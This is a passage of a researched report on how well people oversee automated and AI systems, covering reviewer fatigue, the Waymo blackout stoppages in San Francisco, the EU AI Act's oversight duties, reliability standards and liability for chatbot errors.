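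People also judge whether an answer is right by features unrelated to its accuracy, such as the length of the explanation. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. They generally overestimated it, and longer explanations raised their estimates even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought the estimates closer to the model's actual accuracy.

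Such warnings help only if the system's confidence has good discrimination. Otherwise, readers who heed them will reject good advice along with bad.

### Sudden hand-overs

A driver whose car asks for help has only seconds to respond, while a reviewer with an hour to spare can reread a file. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20, and drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer.

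Drivers taking over from an automated system touch the wheel or brake before they have full control of the car. In a driving simulator, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The UN lane-keeping rules normally allow ten seconds, which is enough for most people to respond but may be too short for them to regain full control.

Air France flight 447 shows how a trained crew can fail even with several minutes to respond. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to take over.

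The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

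The faulty airspeed readings lasted about a minute or less. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, because the autopilot normally flew that part of the journey and handed control to the pilots only in abnormal conditions.

The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading became valid again and the warning returned. An AI agent's warnings could fail in a similar way if they depend on the same data as its decisions. If a customer file loads only partly, the agent might lose both the evidence it needs and the evidence that would lower its confidence.

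### Alarms and requests for approval

Hospitals have long dealt with warnings that come too often. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. When most alarms are false, staff learn to ignore them, which is known as *alarm fatigue*.

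Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. It flags 9 wrong decisions and about 50 right ones, so a reviewer finds an error in roughly one in seven flagged cases. If the agent improves to 2 wrong decisions in 1,000, that drops to about one in 29.

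*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes overreliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to how people allocate attention. On this view, a reviewer who has seen 28 sound cases in a row has shifted their attention to something else, and telling them to be careful will not bring it back for long.

Users of coding agents face many requests for approval. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Careful users could produce the same figure if 93% of the requests were sound. But at that rate, a user who stops reading the requests and approves them all will rarely notice a difference.

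Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that new users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a better use of attention, but it only works for actions that a person can still stop or reverse. The study did not measure how many harmful actions either group caught.

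### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis standing at intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these remote staff answer specific questions but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car's software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

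During the power cut, the staff could not keep up with the questions. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Some traffic lights are already dark; by Waymo's account, its cars have no notable problems for the first few hours |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
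| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still off |

Cars that had requested confirmation waited for an answer, and some blocked traffic. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transport authority (SFCTA), reports at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

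The delays affected emergency services. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials reported that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency responders. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's hotline for emergency services, meant for reporting stuck cars, was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

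#### How much the requests contributed

Waymo's explanation came in stages. Two days after the power cut, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile phone coverage had cut the cars off from remote staff. The next day, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the delays to a backlog caused by a spike in confirmation requests. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. In January, it declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the figures three weeks later.

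The timeline supports Waymo's explanation, because service broke down within an hour of the surge in requests. But nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1,593 stops the surge caused. In its filing, Waymo attributes some of them to ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, and gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times. The head of the city's emergency department recalled that problems with the cars began almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with several trouble-free hours.

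#### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. It has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. One of its managers explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that it can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the power cut without requesting confirmation. The company told the hearing that it had improved training for hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

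Marking a region replaces hundreds of similar questions with one human decision. It also removes a human check from each crossing, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark intersections without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although it is unclear how many of them people had confirmed.

The change applies to only one of the causes of mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

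### When escalations arrive together

Staffing plans often assume that requests arrive independently. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute. The average is 8 requests a minute. If the cars' problems are unrelated, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a week, so a team that can answer 20 a minute appears to have ample staff.

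If a power cut raises each car's chance of requesting help to 10%, the team receives about 80 requests in the first minute and can answer a quarter of them. The yearly average would hardly change, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the risk. Stalled cars can also delay one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

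Many software agents can also escalate at once for the same reason. When a bank changes the format of its statements, every agent that reads them may escalate on the same morning. An operator can prepare by testing how the system behaves when most of its agents escalate at once, and by grouping requests that have the same cause. The system also needs a default action that stays safe during a long wait, which rules out leaving a car stopped in the middle of an intersection.

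### Remedies for reviewers

Operators can add *planted test cases*, which contain known mistakes, to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to set an escalation threshold.

Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planting errors makes them more common, so reviewers could miss fewer, though they may also reject more sound decisions. Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and they reveal little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

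Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. This preserves an independent opinion, but reviewers may still abandon it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and many still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, compared using AI as a first opinion with using it as a second opinion. Both approaches improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

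Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer may work better if they cannot simply switch to it afterwards. Software can record both answers and send any disagreement to a second person. In Chanda and colleagues' data, this would have sent at least 219 of 736 decisions (30%) to a second person, including all 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The second review takes a lot of staff time, so it suits decisions where an error would do great harm.

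Designers can also force people to think in other ways, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier study of such measures, people relied on the AI too much less often, but also accepted less of its correct advice. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its review software by asking staff which version they preferred might therefore pick a less effective one.

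Rotating staff helps with both fatigue and loss of skill. In Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, people watching a dial for rare, small irregularities missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. For this reason, European aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. Breaks alone don't maintain skill, because reviewers who only approve an AI's decisions get little practice in making their own. An insurer could have each claims handler decide some ordinary claims from scratch every week. After the Air France accident, the BEA similarly recommended regular training in manual flying, including at high altitude.

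Some of the most direct evidence supports limiting alerts. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe a heart-monitoring ward at Boston Medical Center where staff worked out which alarms had never required anyone to act. The ward then removed duplicate and self-correcting alarms and adjusted the thresholds that triggered the rest. Audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the hospital found no harm to patients from the change.

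An operator of AI agents can do the same with its approval records. If users have approved thousands of requests to read files in a project folder and no harm has followed, the agent can stop asking about them. It should still ask before deleting a database, even if users approve nearly every request, because one refusal may prevent a loss larger than the effort of all the approvals. A fixed limit on alerts is riskier, since a limit of 20 a day would suppress most warnings on a day when a problem affects every agent at once.

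## What laws and standards require

Few of the precautions described so far are compulsory for every operator. Lawmakers who want to require them can limit how often a system may fail dangerously and demand evidence that it stays within that limit. They can also require developers to follow certain procedures and document the results. The European Union's AI Act, the main general law on AI in Europe, relies mostly on procedures and documents.

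### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, which include screening job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who receives public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. An airline's refund agent is in neither group, so most of these duties would not apply to it.

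The European Commission publishes the EU AI Act article by article. The most relevant articles here are Article 13 on information for users, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and Article 86 on explanations of individual decisions. In the Act, the *provider* is the company that supplies a system and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring predictable failure. The provider's instructions must give the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. For example, if a provider knows that its benefits system makes more mistakes on claims from self-employed people, the deployer should be able to read this in the instructions and check those claims. But the provider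 does not have to supply a confidence score or show that the score separates right decisions from wrong ones. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
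- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border, migration and asylum work.

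The power to override an output gives reviewers some of the authority they need. The duty to make them aware of automation bias is weaker. A provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in a training manual, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that awareness alone helps people catch mistakes. Planted test cases would measure whether reviewers catch them, but Article 14 does not require such tests.

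Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It sets no numerical threshold, so two providers of similar benefits systems could declare 95% and 99.9% accuracy and each argue that its figure was appropriate. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to faults, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this but don't have to. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

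Technical standards are supposed to settle how providers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the human oversight standard as still under development.

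Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that affect them and of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure. The right applies when a decision relies on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly serious effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

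This right does not include a faithful explanation of the model. A benefits agency could explain that its system flagged a claim and that a caseworker then refused it because the applicant's income was over the limit. The applicant could check the income figure, but would not learn why the model flagged the claim.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the article may have little effect because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a phone company refused a customer a contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation under the GDPR. The court suggested that a company could show how different personal data would have changed the result, much like the test of changing one factor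 described earlier. Article 86 adds most where a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules are aimed at fully automated decisions.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

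| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Articles 13 to 15 follow the first two dates. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then, although a court could read the dates differently.

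Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling units of the same type and model. A company could release a recruitment system in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the new duties. This gives providers a reason to delay large improvements, including ones that would make failures easier to foresee.

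The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Lawmakers are to write them into the laws for those sectors instead. The Omnibus extended this approach to machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

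### Industries that set limits on failure

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants work to a number. IEC 61508, the general standard for *functional safety*, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It has four safety integrity levels, and the designer chooses one according to how bad an accident would be and how likely it is without protection. For equipment that acts only in emergencies, the limits are:

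| Level | Highest average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 |

Aviation rules also tie the permitted failure rate to severity. Catastrophic failures are limited to one per billion flight hours. Hazardous failures, which may kill a few people, are limited to about one per ten million hours, and major failures, which greatly reduce safety margins, to about one per 100,000. The rules also require that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that fault is.

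These industries do not usually assign a failure rate to the software itself. Engineers can estimate from records how often a valve sticks, but a software fault is a design mistake that recurs whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, therefore require stricter development and testing for more critical functions. For the most critical flight software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. Such a test makes sense for a program with readable rules, but it reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers.

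Aviation also relies on procedures and documents, but an aircraft maker has to use them to persuade a regulator that the aircraft meets a fixed limit on harm before anyone flies. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance and choose their own accuracy level.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that British financial regulators require firms to identify their important services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. The rules assume that components will fail, so firms do not have to estimate how often.

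This approach can miss a loss of accuracy because firms usually measure disruption by how long a service is unavailable. Shelby describes a credit model that becomes less accurate as a lender takes on a new kind of customer. The model still answers every application on time, so the monitoring software reports no fault. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how far a model's calibration can slip before they treat the service as having failed. For example, a lender could switch to manual decisions if fewer than 90% of the loans its model rated 95% safe were being repaid.

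### Why a failure limit is hard to demonstrate

The simplest way to show that a system meets a limit is to test it repeatedly without seeing a failure. If each trial has a probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no higher than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

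n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If each trial is an hour of flight, the last row equals about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. The researchers behind the reliability metrics sent Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to a US standards agency. The response estimates that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing that an agent meets those rates would take roughly 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

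A good system can easily fail such a test. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, the system has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The tester can allow one failure, but this raises the number of trials needed to about 4,740.

Collecting enough relevant trials is harder than running a large number of them. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 results, but they cover only 100 tasks and could all miss the foreign-currency requests that the agent gets wrong. The trials also have to resemble actual use, which changes when customers bring new kinds of request or deliberately look for weaknesses. When the provider updates the model, the earlier results apply to the old version. Engineers who alter a valve can often work out which old test results still hold, but nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks.

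Designers can reduce the testing needed by adding a separate safeguard. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in at most 1 task in 1,000, and a check in ordinary software misses at most 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, a dangerous action gets through about once in a million tasks. Testing each part takes about 3,000 trials, compared with 3 million for the whole system. But the designer also has to show that the misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same customer file.

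### Cars that reach their limits

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a vehicle to recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, or when something has failed, and to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The manufacturer must also set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible limit.

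By the calculation above, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate this on the road, which would take 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, about eight years. The approval process therefore also uses simulations, track tests, an audit of the company's safety management and reports from vehicles in service.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car that may need a person to take over must give that person enough time to do so, and must be able to cope safely if they don't respond. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The company that obtained the car's self-driving authorisation is responsible instead. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

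California's Assembly Bill 1777 has applied to driverless cars since July 2026. Manufacturers must keep a telephone line open for emergency services and, when officials declare an area off limits, direct their cars within two minutes to leave or avoid it. These rules address some of the complaints that followed the San Francisco power cut. But an instruction to leave helps only if the cars can move without each one waiting for a person to confirm that it is safe.

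### What medical-device regulators expect

A 2016 US law exempts some programs that advise doctors from being classed as medical devices, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the basis will judge it for themselves. Chanda and colleagues' experiment with cited answers casts doubt on that assumption.

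For AI that does count as a device, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks the changes bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer still needs fresh evidence after an update, but the plan sets out in advance what that evidence must be.

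The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published joint principles in 2021, which recommend testing how well the person and the AI perform together. That would expose problems that testing the software alone would miss, such as doctors following bad advice.

The EU's medical-device law requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from any single fault as far as possible. Many AI devices will also have to meet the AI Act's duties from August 2028. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which of these duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection.

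None of these rules sets a single failure rate for all devices. Regulators generally weigh a device's benefits against its risks, often by comparing it with existing care. The MASAI trial made this comparison using a limit on interval cancers. Such comparisons need far fewer patients than proving a very low failure rate.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on responsibility for a chatbot's mistake. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website,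 whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

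This decision means that a link to the right answer may not protect an operator if the text beside it is wrong. But the case is a weaker precedent than people often suggest, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Princeton University's submission nevertheless describes the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so a company with records of careful testing might have a better defence, although it would still have to explain why the chatbot contradicted the company's policy.

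Compensation does little to make failures predictable. Most customers will not sue over a few hundred dollars, and many will never find out that the answer was wrong. Larger harms may put more pressure on companies. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it would not have covered Moffatt's fare.

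### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments require a person to oversee any algorithm that affects the public. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, on the available evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms do.

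Suppose a caseworker has to approve 60 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes, without access to the data behind the AI's recommendations. If she approves a wrong refusal, the record shows that a human made the decision. The agency can blame her for missing the error, although it chose the software, the workload and the information on her screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has made a similar point about reviewers of banned Gmail accounts, who have many cases and a tight schedule.

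The GDPR can encourage token human review. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation may be able to escape the restriction by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

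Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. The radiologists and pathologists in the trials described earlier worked well with AI, but they were specialists doing a familiar task with the evidence in front of them, and the caseworker's situation is very different. The AI Act's requirements for competence, training and authority address part of his criticism, but they do not make a deployer show that its overseers catch errors.

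People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can take them into account. That is a good reason to provide a right of appeal, but a poor reason to have an official approve thousands of decisions that nobody has questioned.

Green proposes that governments replace human oversight with institutional oversight as their main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the justification won approval in a democratic public review.

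Under this proposal, the agency in the example would have to test its caseworkers at 60 cases a day before it bought the system. If they caught 20% of planted errors, the agency could not present them as a safeguard. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that can change the workload. But an agency could still commission a favourable study, and few members of the public have the time or knowledge to find the study's faults. The proposal also applies only to governments, so it would not have covered Air Canada.

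*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. Its principles include collective decisions and limited terms of office. These would make it harder for one careless reviewer to approve everything, but each decision would take more staff time.

### Requiring measurements before deployment

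Green demands evidence about overseers, and the Princeton researchers recommend gathering it about the systems themselves. Organisations would set thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and move an agent out of testing only once it met them. The thresholds would be higher for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. Organisations would repeat the measurements regularly, because newer models are not always more reliable. They would also share reports of failures, as airlines do.

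Requiring companies to measure these properties and publish the results would fill a gap, because a success rate alone does not reveal them. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so the EU could do some of this without a new law.

Compulsory pass marks are harder to justify with the present tests. Even a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study would rule out only failure rates above about 11%, and on the 165 GAIA questions, only rates above about 1.8%. Neither result would come close to establishing the 99.9% reliability that the researchers consider necessary for critical work. Developers would also have a reason to train for a fixed public test.

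Busy services can collect much better evidence from their own work. An airline that receives 1,000 refund requests a day could have an agent draft a decision on each one while staff continued to decide independently. It would have 3,000 comparisons after three days, though it should continue longer to include holidays and cancelled flights. The airline would also learn which kinds of request the agent gets wrong. A regulator could require such a trial before an agent pays refunds without review, and a shorter one after each update.

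Measuring failure rates in trials works for common decisions whose errors are easy to observe. It cannot show that an agent will delete a production database less than once in a million tasks, because no company can run that many trials before deployment. For harm of that kind, a rule that denies the agent permission to delete the database, or requires a tested backup, is easier to verify than any failure rate.
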